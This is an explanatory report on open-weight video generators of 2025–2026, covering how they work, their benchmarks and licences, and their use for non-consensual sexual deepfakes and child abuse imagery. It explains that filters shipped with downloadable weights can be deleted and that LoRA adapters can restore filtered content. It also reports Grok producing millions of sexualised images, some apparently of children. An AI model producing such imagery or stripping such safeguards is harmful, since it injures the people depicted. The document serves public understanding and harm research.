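# Open video generation models of 2025 and their use for deepfakes

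## How open video generators work, and where they stood at the start of 2025

A video generator is a program that produces a short clip from a written description (text-to-video) or from a starting picture, with or without a description (image-to-video). It consists mostly of neural networks, and what a network can do depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Models released this way are called open-weight. During 2025 several companies, most of them Chinese, published open-weight video generators, and some people used them to make sexual videos of real people without consent.

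Popular video generators are built the same way, as Dai, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *WaveAlign*, a paper on speeding them up. A typical example is Wan 2.1, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in February 2025 in versions with 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters.

### From a prompt to a clip

Wan 2.1 runs three networks in sequence. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers. Guided by those numbers, a diffusion transformer (DiT) turns random noise into a latent, a compressed numerical form of a video, in about 50 steps. The decoder of a video autoencoder (VAE) then expands the latent into frames.

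Developers train the autoencoder first because the transformer works entirely on latents. The encoder compresses a video into a latent, the decoder rebuilds the video, and training penalises differences between the original and the copy. Alibaba's Wan Team (2025) reported in *Wan* that its encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and time by a factor of four. It stores 16 numbers at each remaining position, compared with three colour values per pixel in the original. The first frame shrinks only in height and width, so a still image counts as a one-frame video and the team could train on images and clips together. The network processes at most four frames at a time and carries over a few intermediate results from the previous group, which keeps memory use low regardless of the clip's length.

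The team chose umT5, a multilingual language model with 5.3 billion parameters, as the text encoder after two larger chat models gave worse training results. The encoder passes the prompt on as a sequence of 512 vectors. Users' prompts tend to be much shorter than the training captions, so the team also recommends an optional first step in which another language model expands the prompt. In one example, a sentence about a Viking fighting a mammoth became a paragraph specifying leather armour, cool lighting and a high camera angle.

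The diffusion transformer generates the latent frames. It cuts each one into patches of 2×2 positions and treats every patch as one token, the unit on which a transformer operates. In the 14-billion-parameter version, each token becomes a vector of 5,120 numbers and passes through 40 blocks. Each block applies self-attention, which updates every token with a weighted mix of the tokens from every frame of the clip. This can keep a face consistent from the first frame to the last. Cross-attention then mixes in the prompt vectors, and a feed-forward layer processes each token on its own.

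### Flow matching

What the transformer outputs is a direction. The Wan Team trained it by flow matching, a method in which a network learns which way to move from noise towards real data. Take the latent of a training video, x₁, and a block of random noise of the same size, x₀. Draw a number t between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

At t = 0 the mixture xₜ is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the clean video. In between it lies on the straight line that joins them. As t grows, xₜ moves along that line at a constant velocity:

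vₜ = x₁ − x₀

The network receives xₜ, t and the prompt, but neither x₁ nor x₀, and its task is to predict vₜ. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction:

L = E ‖u(xₜ, c, t; θ) − vₜ‖²

Here u is the network's output, c is the sequence of prompt vectors and θ is the set of weights. The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences over all latent values, and E means the average over training videos with their captions, draws of noise and values of t.

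Suppose that, for a single latent value, the noise is −1, the true value is 3 and t is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0, and the velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4. Starting from 0 and moving at velocity 4 for the remaining 0.75 of the time reaches the true value, 3.

The program generates a video in small steps, running the network again after each one to get a new direction. One step would be enough if the network could predict the velocity exactly, but many different videos could lie behind the same noisy mixture, and a network trained on squared error predicts the average of the directions that lead to them. Near pure noise, that average points toward a blur. *HunyuanVideo* (Kong, Tian and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on a generator from the Chinese company Tencent, uses the simplest stepping procedure, Euler's method, which adds the predicted velocity times the step size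 to the current latent. Its settings for a 50-step run put half the steps in the noisiest eighth of the path, because most of the change happens early.

Each step usually takes two passes through the network, one with the prompt and one without. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two outputs, which makes the clip follow the prompt more closely. This technique is called classifier-free guidance.

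### What an 81-frame clip costs

An 81-frame clip at 1280×720 lasts about five seconds at 16 frames a second. It passes through Wan 2.1 in these sizes:

| Form | Dimensions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 81 frames × 720 × 1280 × 3 colours | about 224 million values |
| Latent | 21 frames × 90 × 160 × 16 | about 4.8 million values |
| Tokens | 21 frames × 45 × 80 | 75,600 tokens |

The first frame becomes one latent frame, and the other 80 are compressed four to one into 20, for a total of 21. On every pass, each of the 40 blocks uses self-attention to compare every token with every other, which makes about 5.7 billion pairs per block. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs but only doubles the work in the other layers.

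The layer sizes on the model page, Wan-AI's *Wan2.1* (2025), are enough to work out how the arithmetic divides between attention and the other layers. (Wan-AI is Alibaba's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.) If s is the number of tokens and h is the vector length of 5,120, attention, which compares and mixes the tokens, takes about 4·s²·h operations per block, or 117 trillion. The other layers take about 22.8·s·h², or 45 trillion, so attention accounts for some 72% of the arithmetic. Over 40 blocks, 50 steps and two passes, the total is about 650 quadrillion operations for one clip. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, put the figure at 652 quadrillion and took 1,833 seconds, about half an hour, to generate the clip on an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre processors.

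Attention also takes up most of the measured running time. Dai and colleagues found that it took 73% of the generation time for an 81-frame 720p clip on the small Wan 2.1 model, and 86% for a 401-frame clip, with 364,000 tokens, on the large one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Fast Video Generation with Sliding Tile Attention* that attention took 800 of the 945 seconds Tencent's HunyuanVideo needed to generate a five-second 720p clip.

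Compression therefore determines whether a home graphics card can run a model at all. A transformer that cut raw 720p frames into 2×2 patches would have to process 18.7 million tokens for the same clip, 247 times as many, with about 61,000 times the attention computation. Even with the autoencoder, the 14-billion-parameter model is hard to fit on a home card. Its weights alone take up 28 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, and NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card of the time, has 24. The 1.3-billion-parameter model needs only 8.19 gigabytes, and Wan-AI reports that it generates a five-second clip in about four minutes on that card. Those clips are 480p, which reduces the count to 32,760 tokens and the attention computation to less than a fifth of what a compressed 720p clip requires.

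Stronger compression eases this limit. One next-generation model, described in Wan-AI's *Wan2.2* (2025), has an autoencoder that shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 each, so the same clip needs a quarter of the tokens and a sixteenth of the attention work. The model has 5 billion parameters and makes a five-second 720p clip in under nine minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

Cutting the number of steps helps even more. In *TurboDiffusion*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) retrained Wan 2.1 to work in three or four steps, skipped about 90% of the attention comparisons and stored numbers in 8 bits. On an RTX 5090, a newer consumer card, generating a five-second 720p clip with the 14-billion-parameter model took 24 seconds instead of 4,767, not counting decoding or text encoding. They judged quality by comparing sample clips side by side, so the effect on quality across a wide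 range of prompts is less certain than the speed-up. Still, half an hour on data-centre hardware is a poor guide to how long a hobbyist had to wait by the end of 2025.

### Starting pictures and LoRA adapters

Image-to-video models work the same way, with a picture as an extra input. Wan takes the user's picture as the first frame, fills the remaining frames with zeros and encodes the result. It stacks this latent with the noisy one and a mask that marks which frames to keep and which to generate. Each position then carries 36 numbers: 16 of noisy video, 16 from the picture and 4 from the mask. A separate image encoder also summarises the picture, and the summary enters through cross-attention, much as the prompt does. Tencent's simpler design for HunyuanVideo replaces the first latent frame with the picture's latent and labels that frame as free of noise.

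Either way, the model can animate someone who was not in its training data, because the photograph shows the face and body and the model generates the movement.

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter changes what the model itself can do. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which for a model with 14 billion weights takes far more memory than a home computer has. LoRA training keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. For a 5,120 × 5,120 weight matrix W, the adapter learns two thin matrices, B (5,120 × r) and A (r × 5,120), and the layer computes with W + BA. With r = 16, B and A together hold about 164,000 numbers, or 0.6% of the 26 million in W.

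An adapter is a small file, trained on a modest set of examples, that adds a new subject, style or action to a model. Users can share it separately, load it on top of the published weights and combine it with other adapters. Wan-AI's page for Wan 2.1 points to outside software that trains LoRA adapters for the model. Animators use adapters to keep a character consistent, and other people use them to make pornography of a particular person.

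### Open weights, open source and removable filters

Companies often call these releases open source, but the term means more than publishing a file of weights. Open source software comes with its source code, and anyone may use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. A neural network's weights are closer to a finished product than to source code. An outsider would also need the training data and training code to rebuild the network or inspect it fully.

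DeepLearning.AI's *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap*, a news article of December 2024, called HunyuanVideo open source. But it also reported that Tencent had not disclosed the training datasets, and that the licence covered only developers with fewer than 100 million monthly users who lived outside the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Wan 2.1 comes closer to being open source, since Alibaba published its weights and code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but Alibaba described the training data without releasing them. Whether a model is fully open source matters little for misuse, because making a deepfake requires the weights and a program to run them, and both kinds of release provide these.

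Open weights also let users remove safety filters. A filter is normally a separate program that checks the prompt before generation or the frames afterwards, and blocks what it recognises as forbidden. On a company's own website, it runs on the company's servers, where users cannot remove it. When a company ships the filter with downloadable weights, it runs on the user's machine as a few lines in a script, and the generator works just as well if the user deletes them. The company cannot fix this later because it does not control copies that people have already downloaded.

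A developer can instead build the restriction into the weights, for example by removing sexual material from the training set. Deleting a line of code will not undo that, but a LoRA adapter can teach the model what the developer left out. Licence terms have no effect on what the software will produce, though they may matter in court. Wan-AI's page, for example, forbids sharing content that breaks the law or harms individuals.

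### The position at the end of 2024

The strongest video generators of 2024 were closed. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced Sora in February, and other companies raced to match its quality. By December, users could choose among Kling from the Chinese company Kuaishou, Gen-3 from the American company Runway, Hailuo from the Chinese company MiniMax and several others. Google had also announced Veo 2. Open-weight models such as Mochi existed, but Kong and colleagues wrote that recent open models were still far behind Sora and Meta's unreleased Movie Gen.

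Tencent's HunyuanVideo, released on December 3, 2024, was the most serious attempt to catch up with closed models. It has 13 billion parameters, the most of any open video model at the time. Like Wan 2.1, it trains by flow matching, and it compresses video by the same factors. In a test reported on Tencent's model page, *HunyuanVideo* (2024), about 60 professional evaluators rated clips generated from 1,533 prompts. HunyuanVideo had the best overall score, 41.3%, against 37.7% for the runner-up, an unnamed Chinese system, and 27.4% for Gen-3. It led because of its score for motion, while Gen-3 and two of the Chinese systems tested scored higher on visual quality.

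That first place deserves less weight because Tencent ran the comparison itself, left out Sora, Movie Gen and Veo 2, and tested a higher-quality version of the model than the faster one it had released. On VBench, a public benchmark that scores clips automatically, the Wan Team listed the released version at 83.24%, just behind Hailuo at 83.41% and about a point behind Sora at 84.28%. HunyuanVideo had probably caught up with many commercial models but not passed the best of them.

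It was also hard to run at home. Tencent listed a minimum of 60 gigabytes of graphics memory for a 720p clip and 45 for a smaller format, and a single 720p clip took 1,904 seconds to generate on one graphics processor. A compressed version of the weights, published two weeks later, cut memory use by about 10 gigabytes. The December release accepted only text, and the image-to-video version, which could start from a photograph, was still only planned.

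## The main releases, from Cosmos to LTX-2

By the end of February 2025, some other open models could start from a photograph and one could run on a home graphics card, overcoming HunyuanVideo's two main limits. Later releases improved picture quality and reduced the memory requirement further, and LTX-2 added sound.

| Model | Maker | Weights published | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
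| Cosmos 1.0 | NVIDIA (US) | January 2025 | 4 to 14 billion | NVIDIA's own |
| Step-Video-T2V | StepFun (China) | February 2025 | 30 billion | MIT |
| Wan 2.1 | Alibaba (China) | February 25, 2025 | 1.3 and 14 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| HunyuanVideo-I2V | Tencent (China) | March 2025 | 13 billion | Tencent's own |
| SkyReels V2 | Skywork (China) | April 2025 | 1.3 and 14 billion | Skywork's own |
| Wan 2.2 | Alibaba | July 28, 2025 | 5 and 27 billion | Apache 2.0 |
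| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Tencent | November 2025 | 8.3 billion | Tencent's own |
| LTX-2 | Lightricks (Israel) | January 2026 | 19 billion | Lightricks' own |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax (China) | August 3, 2026 | 33 billion | MiniMax's own |

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences allow almost any use, including commercial use. A company's own licence adds conditions, such as a revenue limit or a list of excluded countries.

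### Early 2025

At the start of 2025, NVIDIA released Cosmos, a family of what it calls world foundation models. These models take a picture or short clip and a description, and generate video of what happens next. NVIDIA meant them for developers of robots and self-driving cars, who need training footage of situations that are rare or dangerous to film. It released two designs, a diffusion transformer and an autoregressive model, which predicts each piece of a video from the ones before, much as a chatbot generates text.

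StepFun followed in mid-February with Step-Video-T2V, then the largest open video generator according to Pandaily's *Alibaba Open Sources Video Generation Model Wanxiang 2.1, Performance Surpasses Sora*. At two bytes each, its weights alone take up 60 gigabytes. Its technical advance was an autoencoder that shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 and time by a factor of eight, leaving an eighth as many latent positions as in HunyuanVideo. The model could generate clips of up to 204 frames.

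For SkyReels V1, also released in February, Skywork took the cheaper route of further training an existing model, HunyuanVideo. It used about ten million film and television clips to make faces and gestures look more like acting. Skywork also released an image-to-video version a few weeks before Tencent released its own.

Alibaba (2025) released Wan 2.1 on the evening of February 25 as four models: two text-to-video models, with 14 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, and two 14-billion-parameter image-to-video models, for 480p and 720p. The release stood out for combining a permissive licence, image-to-video from the first day and a small model that needs only 8.19 gigabytes of graphics memory, although no single feature was as new as Step-Video's compression. In its announcement, Alibaba promised a five-second clip in about four minutes on "standard personal laptops", but its model page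 gives that time for an RTX 4090, so most laptops would have taken longer.

The team also put much of its effort into the training data. *Wan* describes a first round of automatic filters that removed about half of the collected material, including footage that was blurred, overexposed or had too much text on screen. Another filter removed computer-generated images, because the team had found that even a share below 10% could noticeably harm the model. The team then sorted videos into six grades of motion, discarded shaky footage and used fewer of the clips with little movement. To teach the model to write legible signs and captions, it generated hundreds of millions of pictures of Chinese characters on a white background.

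Alibaba reported that Wan 2.1 scored 86.22% on VBench, the highest score on the benchmark's public leaderboard at the time. Sora was about two points behind and HunyuanVideo about three. VBench runs 16 automatic checks on clips generated from a fixed set of prompts. Some measure the video itself, such as whether a subject keeps its appearance, whether the image flickers and how much motion there is. Others measure how well the video matches the prompt, for example whether the right objects appear in the right colours and positions. The first group counts four times as much as the second in the total score.

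A two-point lead on a test such as VBench does not guarantee that people will prefer the clips. In *Token2Tile*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran several VBench checks on Wan 2.1 and MiniMax H3, the open model that human voters ranked highest in late 2026. Wan 2.1 scored higher on subject consistency (97.5% against 88.2%) and aesthetic quality (59.0% against 57.2%). The comparison is not quite fair to H3, because its clips had three times as many frames, which gives a subject more time to change. Even so, the older model's higher scores are a reason to give human votes more weight than VBench.

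Two more releases in the spring built on existing models. In March, Tencent released HunyuanVideo-I2V, which added image-to-video generation to HunyuanVideo, along with code for training LoRA adapters that add special effects. Skywork's SkyReels V2, released in April, is based on the design of Wan 2.1 but handles noise differently. In ordinary flow matching, every frame of a clip has the same noise level t. SkyReels V2 gives different frames different levels, a method called diffusion forcing, so it can finish earlier frames while later ones are still noisy and keep adding new frames to the end of a video. In principle this removes the limit on length, although small errors can build up as the video grows.

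### Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5

Alibaba's Wan 2.2, released in July, splits denoising between two expert networks of about 14 billion parameters each. One handles the early steps, when the latent is mostly noise and the scene's layout and movement take shape, and the other fills in detail in the later steps. The Tencent Hunyuan Foundation Model Team's *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) gives the total as 27 billion parameters, with 14 billion active at a time. Each step therefore takes about as much arithmetic as in Wan 2.1, but the weights occupy about 54 gigabytes instead of 28. Because the switch happens only once per clip, a program can load the experts one after the other instead of holding both in graphics memory.

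Alibaba also offered a 5-billion-parameter version that compresses video more heavily so that it can run on consumer graphics cards. Tencent's team, a direct competitor, judged this smaller model's motion too unstable and its images too plain for professional work. Tencent released HunyuanVideo 1.5, a single network of 8.3 billion parameters. Its new autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 16, up from eight in the 2024 version, and stores 32 numbers at each position instead of 16. The latent for a given clip is therefore half as large. The model generates clips of five to ten seconds at up to 720p, and a second network can enlarge them to 1080p.

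The other main change was sparse attention, which skips comparisons that are unlikely to matter. The program divides the latent into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture over a few frames, and averages the tokens in each block. It then scores how important every other block is to a given one:

importance = λ · similarity − β · redundancy

Similarity measures how closely the two averages match, and redundancy measures how much the candidate block repeats what others already contain. λ and β set the balance. The program selects the highest-scoring blocks and combines them with a fixed window of neighbours in space and time.

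Sparse attention cut the time per step for a ten-second 720p clip from 5.51 to 2.95 seconds, a speed-up of 1.87 times. Tencent measured this on eight NVIDIA H800 data-centre processors with no other acceleration. With the usual software optimisations also on, sparse attention cut the full 50-step run from 97 to 58 seconds, a speed-up of 1.66 times. Under the same conditions, the gain was only 7% for a five-second clip, which has far fewer pairs of tokens to skip.

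The memory figure mattered more for home users. Tencent generated a five-second 720p clip on one graphics processor with a peak memory use of 13.6 gigabytes by moving idle parts of the model to the computer's ordinary memory and decoding the video in tiles. The original HunyuanVideo needed 60 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 has more than enough memory for the newer set-up, though Tencent gave no generation time for it.

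Tencent also ran its own quality comparison. It generated one clip per model for each of 300 prompts, and more than 100 professional assessors compared the clips in pairs. The image-to-video test used 300 starting pictures. The figures are the share of votes for each side, and the remaining votes were ties.

| Opponent | Text-to-video: HunyuanVideo 1.5 / opponent | Image-to-video: HunyuanVideo 1.5 / opponent |
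|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 (open) | 34.9% / 17.8% | 45.6% / 33.0% |
| Kling 2.1 Master (closed) | 31.6% / 19.0% | 40.6% / 30.9% |
| Seedance Pro (closed) | 31.7% / 20.7% | 30.6% / 36.4% |
| Google's Veo 3 (closed) | 24.6% / 35.0% | 37.4% / 41.1% |

The test didn't include the newest closed models, although Tencent names Kling 2.5, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 as the leading systems in its introduction. In separate ratings, HunyuanVideo 1.5 fell furthest behind Veo 3 at following text instructions, scoring 61.6 against 73.8. The difference was much smaller when the video started from a picture, which is how someone would animate a photograph of a real person. Wan 2.2 had the highest rating for faithfulness to that picture, 73.5 against 72.2 for Veo 3.

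An outside source supports the result against Wan 2.2. LM Arena, since renamed Arena, is a website where visitors choose between two outputs without knowing which model made which. It converts the votes into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If one model scores d points more than another, voters should prefer it with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead implies that the higher-rated model is preferred in 64% of comparisons. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, which copied the site's scores in February 2026, lists HunyuanVideo 1.5 at 1171 and Wan 2.2 at 1130. That 41-point lead implies that HunyuanVideo 1.5 is preferred in 56% of comparisons. Tencent's figure is 59%, counting each tie as half a win for each model, so the company does not seem to have exaggerated its advantage.

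### LTX-2

The models described so far all produced silent video. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 already generated sound, and LTX-2 brought this to an open model from a larger developer. Lightricks introduced it as a hosted service in October 2025 and published the weights in January 2026, free for companies with less than $10 million in annual revenue.

HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026), in *LTX-2*, argue against the common practice of generating video first and then fitting sound to it, because each depends on the other. Speech determines how lips move, and the visible room determines how speech echoes. Their model generates both at once in two connected transformers, a large one for video and a smaller one for audio, each with its own autoencoder. One audio token covers a twenty-fifth of a second. In every layer, the video and audio tokens draw information from each other, using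 only their positions in time and not where things are in the picture.

The paper's abstract lists 14 billion parameters for video and 5 billion for audio, but its conclusion lists 13 billion and 3 billion. The paper's speed test and the names of the downloadable files both use a total of 19 billion, which matches the abstract.

Guidance also has an extra part. Ordinary classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. LTX-2 does the same for the difference that the other medium makes:

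û = u(x, c, m) + s₁ · [u(x, c, m) − u(x, ∅, m)] + s₂ · [u(x, c, m) − u(x, c, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy latent of the video or the audio, c is the prompt, m is the information from the other stream, and ∅ marks an omitted input. Raising s₂ improves the match between sound and picture. HaCohen and colleagues set s₂ to 3 for both streams, and s₁ to 3 for video and 7 for audio.

LTX-2 can generate 20 seconds of video with stereo sound. In longer clips, the sound and picture tend to drift out of sync. In scenes with several speakers, the model sometimes gives a line to the wrong person.

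In Lightricks' own speed test, on an H100 with 121 frames at 720p, LTX-2 took 1.22 seconds per step and Wan 2.2 took 22.30, about 18 times as long, even though LTX-2 also generates sound. Most of the difference probably comes from compression. LTX-Video, the earlier Lightricks model on which LTX-2 builds, packs a block of 32×32 pixels over eight frames into one token, while Wan's 14-billion-parameter models pack 16×16 pixels over four frames. LTX-Video therefore uses an eighth as many tokens for the same video. The test used one pass through the network per step, but with full guidance LTX-2 needs three and Wan two, which would reduce LTX-2's advantage to roughly twelvefold.

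The claims about LTX-2's quality are weaker. HaCohen and colleagues write that people in Lightricks' internal studies rated it about as highly as Veo 3 and Sora 2, but they publish no figures. LTX-2 did worse in independent voting. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in June 2026, the better of two LTX-2 versions scored 929, compared with 1,072 for Sora 2 Pro and 1,094 for Veo 3.1. At those scores, voters would choose either of the other two models over LTX-2 about seven times in ten. The evidence is mixed on how LTX-2 compares with silent open models. HaCohen and colleagues cite an Artificial Analysis ranking from November 2025 that put it above Wan 2.2, but it scored 20 points below Wan 2.2 on LM Arena in February 2026.

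### The position in late 2026

By then Alibaba had stopped publishing its best video models. Wan 2.6, from December 2025, has no open-weights label in Artificial Analysis' June ranking. In September 2026 Arena marked the Alibaba model in third place for text-to-video as proprietary. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, identifies the newcomer in the top three as Wan 3.0. HaCohen and colleagues describe Wan 2.5 as open source, apparently by mistake, since Alibaba launched it as an online service without weights. Wan 2.2 therefore seems to be the last main version that anyone can download.

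Lightricks followed LTX-2 with LTX-2.3 in March 2026 and LTX-2.5 in August. NVIDIA's Cosmos line has reached Cosmos 3, whose image-to-video models ranked second and third among open models for silent clips in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*. Artificial Analysis' November rankings of open models with sound include no successor to Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5, or any other Tencent model.

The most important newcomer was MiniMax H3. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 dates the release of its weights to August 3 in *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026). H3 accepts text, pictures, video and audio together and generates clips of up to 15 seconds with stereo sound. MiniMax released it as an open-weight model but withheld the part that produces 2K resolution and the part that prepares prompts and reference material, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an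 AI video ranking*. People who run H3 themselves get at most 768p, though they can fine-tune it on particular characters or styles.

Its licence is also much narrower than Wan's. It permits commercial use only by companies with less than $20 million in revenue. It excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States, and the exclusion covers the finished videos as well as the software, according to *Seedance 2.5 अब लाइव है*, a blog post by Atlas Cloud, which sells access to video models. MiniMax allows organisations in those regions to apply for permission.

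H3 narrowed the gap between open and closed models within two months. In June, before its release, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse led Artificial Analysis' ranking for video with sound, both with a score of 1,211. The best open model, LTX-2.3 Fast, had 976, so voters would have preferred either leader to it 79% of the time. By late August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had Seedance 2.0 at 1,191 and H3 at 1,184, too close to separate. In the firm's later image-to-video ranking, the 768p version of H3 came first with 1,140, two points ahead of two closed models.

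Text-to-video results were slightly less favourable. On Arena in early September, H3 was eighth with a score of 1,462, and the leading Google model had 1,515. That gap implies that voters would prefer Google's model 58% of the time, a modest difference compared with June. On November 13, gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarised a ranking based on Artificial Analysis votes, with at least one open model still in the top three.

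Few other open models performed as well. On November 25, H3 scored 1,159 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, followed by Pika H3 Flex with 1,124 and LTX-2.5 Fast with 939. The 220-point gap between H3 and LTX-2.5 Fast is nearly as large as the gap between open and closed models in June. The image-to-video list follows the same pattern, with Hyperflow H3 in second place. Wu and colleagues describe Hyperflow H3 as a version of H3 retrained to work in eight steps.

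H3 is also hard to run at home. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 66 gigabytes, nearly three times the memory of an RTX 4090. Wu and colleagues used eight H200 data-centre processors, which took 109 seconds to generate a 243-frame clip. Someone with a single consumer card would have to shrink the weights, keep part of the model in ordinary memory or use one of the smaller models from 2025.

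## How the models were used for sexual deepfakes, and what safeguards can do

People were making pornography with Wan 2.1 about 24 hours after Alibaba released it, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. Hobbyists had already shared dozens of short clips. Members of a community that makes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images or videos of a real person made or shared without consent, were also excited about the model. One member wrote the day after the release that Wan handled complicated movement better than Tencent's HunyuanVideo, which was already popular there. The member also mentioned that someone had made a LoRA adapter for a sex act.

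The article is good evidence of how fast users moved. Dozens of clips from a single day reveal little about the number of victims.

### The scale of the harm

The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,440 photo-realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). The foundation is a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and works to remove it. The counts are a better guide than the 26,362% increase, because almost any rise from 13 produces a huge percentage.

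The number of AI videos of child sexual abuse kept growing during 2025. The Japan Times (2025) reported 1,286 for the first half of the year. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives a final count of 3,443 for the full year, which leaves about 2,160 for the second half, two-thirds more than in the first. Analysts placed 65% of the year's AI videos in the most severe category in UK law, compared with 43% of the non-AI criminal videos they saw. Many of the AI videos showed real children whom the analysts could recognise.

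The newest figures are for images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025. This count covers only still images, according to *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (InternetUA, 2026), so it doesn't measure how fast video grew in 2026. Children in the UK also sent a removal service 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (CADE Project, 2026) notes that some of those fakes may come from ordinary image editing.

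All these totals depend on what analysts find and what victims report, and they cover both open and closed AI tools. A count by the Internet Watch Foundation relates more directly to open models. On a single forum in December 2025, it found 202 custom models for making abuse images or videos, some of them trained to reproduce known victims. People who trade such files need a base model they can download and modify. Even so, AI material remained a small share of the foundation's reports.

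### Which generators people used

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, tried to measure which open models people use for sexual content. They chose ten model families, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face in October 2025. They then counted search results for each name in three places:

- six Reddit forums, three of them general and three sexual
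- models on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing sexual AI models, and on a site that archives Civitai's models
- videos on Civitai

The study counted content labelled NSFW ("not safe for work"), which covers sexual material of any kind, consensual or not. Searching specifically for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) would have been legally and ethically risky. For each model family, the researchers divided its share of NSFW results by its share of non-NSFW results. A ratio above 1 means the family is more prominent in sexual content than in other content.

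| Model family | Reddit: NSFW / other share (ratio) | Models: NSFW / other share (ratio) | Videos: NSFW / other share (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% / 15.8% (2.54) | 62.0% / 41.2% (1.50) | 94.1% / 90.6% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% / 24.0% (1.90) | 7.8% / 8.8% (0.89) | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% / 8.7% (0.70) | 15.9% / 23.7% (0.67) | 4.9% / 3.3% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 10.9% (0.04) | 5.9% / 2.5% (2.33) | 1.0% / 6.1% (0.17) |
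| SeedVR2 | 0.0% / 4.7% (0.00) | 0.1% / 0.2% (0.82) | no data |
| CogVideoX | 0.6% / 7.9% (0.08) | 0.7% / 0.8% (0.85) | under 0.1% / under 0.1% (0.61) |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 2.3% / 7.7% (0.30) | 4.0% / 5.6% (0.71) | no data |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 4.7% / 10.1% (0.46) | no data | no data |
| Cosmos | 0.1% / 6.0% (0.01) | 3.0% / 3.7% (0.83) | no data |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% / 4.4% (0.05) | 0.7% / 13.6% (0.05) | no data |

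Wan is the only model family whose share of sexual results was larger than its share of other results on every measure. On Reddit, its share of sexual results was two and a half times its share of the others. On Civitai, it accounted for 94% of sexual videos and 91% of the rest, so its general popularity explains nearly all of its dominance among sexual videos there.

Kamachee and colleagues also describe Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately used for sexual content. The numbers support this only weakly. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each have a ratio above 1 on one of three measures, and their average ratios are 0.95 and 0.85. Stable Video Diffusion, an older model from the British company Stability AI, has a ratio above 1 on one of two measures.

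Some of the lowest ratios may also be underestimates, because "Cosmos" and "mochi" are ordinary words. A picture of a galaxy on a general art forum could count as a mention of NVIDIA's Cosmos model, which would inflate the non-sexual share.

The larger uncertainty is whether NSFW content is a good stand-in for NCII. Much sexual AI video shows invented people, and some shows people who agreed to it. The study checked for one possible distortion, cartoon pornography, and did not find that any of the ten model families leaned towards it, but it could not check consent. Still, a model that easily makes realistic sexual video can also be used to make NCII, and 404 Media found people in an NCII community interested in Wan from the first day. Wan was very probably the main open model for sexual video in late 2025, and probably for NCII too. The study came too early to cover LTX-2 or MiniMax H3.

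### Hosted services failed too

People also made sexual deepfakes with hosted generators. Several of these, most of them Chinese, lacked even basic protections, according to 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn*. Most of the non-consensual videos in that investigation came from mainstream commercial tools, which needed only one picture of the victim. Free tools that users ran themselves took more skill. Hany Farid, a UC Berkeley professor who studies synthetic media, told 404 Media that filtering a generator's output was by then relatively standard. The companies had working filters to copy and controlled the servers on which their own would run.

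The largest known failure involved images. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. A new Grok feature let people edit pictures on X with one click, and its use rose sharply on December 29, 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days beginning on that date, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

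The centre, an advocacy group, based its estimates on a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in that time. Almost 13,000 images in the sample were sexualised, so sampling error has little effect on the estimate for sexualised images. Only 101 appeared to show children, so the total number of those images could be from about 19,000 to 28,000 based on sampling error alone.

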